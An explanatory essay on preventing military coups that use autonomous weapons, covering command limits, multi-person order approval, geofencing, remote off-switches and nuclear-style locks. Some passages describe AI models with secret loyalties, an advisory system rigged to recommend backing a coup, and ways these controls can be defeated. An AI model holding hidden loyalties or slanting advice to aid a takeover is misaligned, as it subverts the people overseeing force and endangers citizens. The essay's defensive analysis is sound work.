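Forethought proposes that nobody should control enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. One way is to keep the ordinary hierarchy, with each junior officer in charge of a small group of machines. If a coup needs 600 machines and nobody may command more than 50 directly, a plotter with 50 of his own must win over at least eleven other officers. This restores the risk, which plotters have always faced, of approaching an informer.

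A limit on numbers, unlike Saddam Hussein's restrictions on his commanders, need not stop officers from communicating or moving their units. But it gives up some of the savings that make automation attractive, and an army at war would be tempted to raise the limit.

The alternative is to let large groups of machines act together but require several people to approve their orders. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvals, and a court might have a veto. Suppose there are five approvers, each with a 30 per cent chance of approving a plotter's order and a 95 per cent chance of being available and willing to approve a lawful one in time.

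| Approvals needed | Plotter's order goes through | Lawful order goes through |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 99.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 98% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 77% |

Requiring four approvals looks like a good compromise, but the figures hold only if the approvers decide independently. If the president had appointed all five for their loyalty and they always voted together, the plotter's order would go through 30 per cent of the time, however many approvals the rules required. The approvers should therefore come from institutions that no one person controls.

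Officials who must approve an order need separate sources of information. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that AI advice can lead to wrong decisions on the use of force even where a human remains formally in control. Five officials who read the same misleading summary may all approve the same illegal order. Forethought describes an extreme case in which someone who controls the military's main advisory system makes every copy recommend supporting a coup.

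Some safeguards would limit the machines themselves. Geofencing, for example, stops a weapon from working outside a permitted area, though anyone who can redraw that area can defeat the limit. Forethought raises the possibility of an absolute ban on autonomous weapons firing on citizens at home, so that only human soldiers could put down an insurrection. Saudi Arabia did something similar by housing its regular army near the borders, away from the capital. The ban would still have to let machines fight foreign invaders, so a president could claim that the people outside the legislature were foreign infiltrators.

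Forethought also wants autonomous weapons to have a remote off-switch that works even if the model does not behave as its developers intended. This would help against a disloyal model, but a plotter or an enemy who got hold of the switch could disable the machines defending the government. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the judges who upheld Anthropic's exclusion were worried about AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The same approval rules could govern the switch, though they would make it slower to use.

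### Nuclear locks and separate custody

Nuclear weapons are the best-known case of controlling force by technical means instead of relying on people's motives. In 1960 members of Congress touring bases in Europe found American bombs on allied aircraft, with little more than a lone American sentry to prevent an unauthorized takeoff. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for the American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. The locks, called permissive action links, keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code that the crew does not normally hold. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

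Some states also keep warheads away from the units that would fire them. China long held most of its warheads in central storage, so a rebellious missile commander would have had missiles without warheads. The value of custody became clear in April 1961, when French generals in Algiers rebelled against President Charles de Gaulle while a nuclear device was ready at a test site in the Algerian desert. Scientists exploded it on 25 April, during the revolt. Historians disagree about whether the French government hurried the test to keep the device from the rebels.

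A lock on a nuclear weapon works the same way whatever its crew believes. That is a better argument for locks than the fact that no mutinous unit is known to have used a nuclear weapon, since few mutineers would have had any use for one. An army could put similar locks on drones' weapons, which would then fire only with a code that several people have to release. An AI model with a secret loyalty could not fire them unless it obtained the code or defeated the lock.

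A lock cannot, however, stop the person who is entitled to the code. The American president alone can order a nuclear launch. Two officers must act together to carry out the order at a missile base, but they check only whether it is authentic and do not judge whether it is wise. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training for this job, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

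Locks also do not settle who is entitled to the code. During the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, the plotters cut Mikhail Gorbachev off from the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear strike. The defence minister, one of the plotters, had his own briefcase.

Armed forces may also weaken a lock they fear will slow them down. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said the Air Force kept the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977, which the Air Force denied. Commanders would have more reason to weaken locks on drones, because an army at war may use drones every hour but hopes never to use a nuclear weapon. If officers had to request a code for every flight, they would soon ask for one that stayed valid all week, which a plotter could also use.

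Custody is also harder to apply to AI. Guards can count warheads, but anyone who gets access to a model's files can copy them. Keeping drones' ammunition under separate guard is more practical, and some rulers have done this with their soldiers' ammunition. But guarding the drones' ammunition would not stop an AI system from tracking legislators' phones and planning their arrest, or human soldiers from carrying out that plan.
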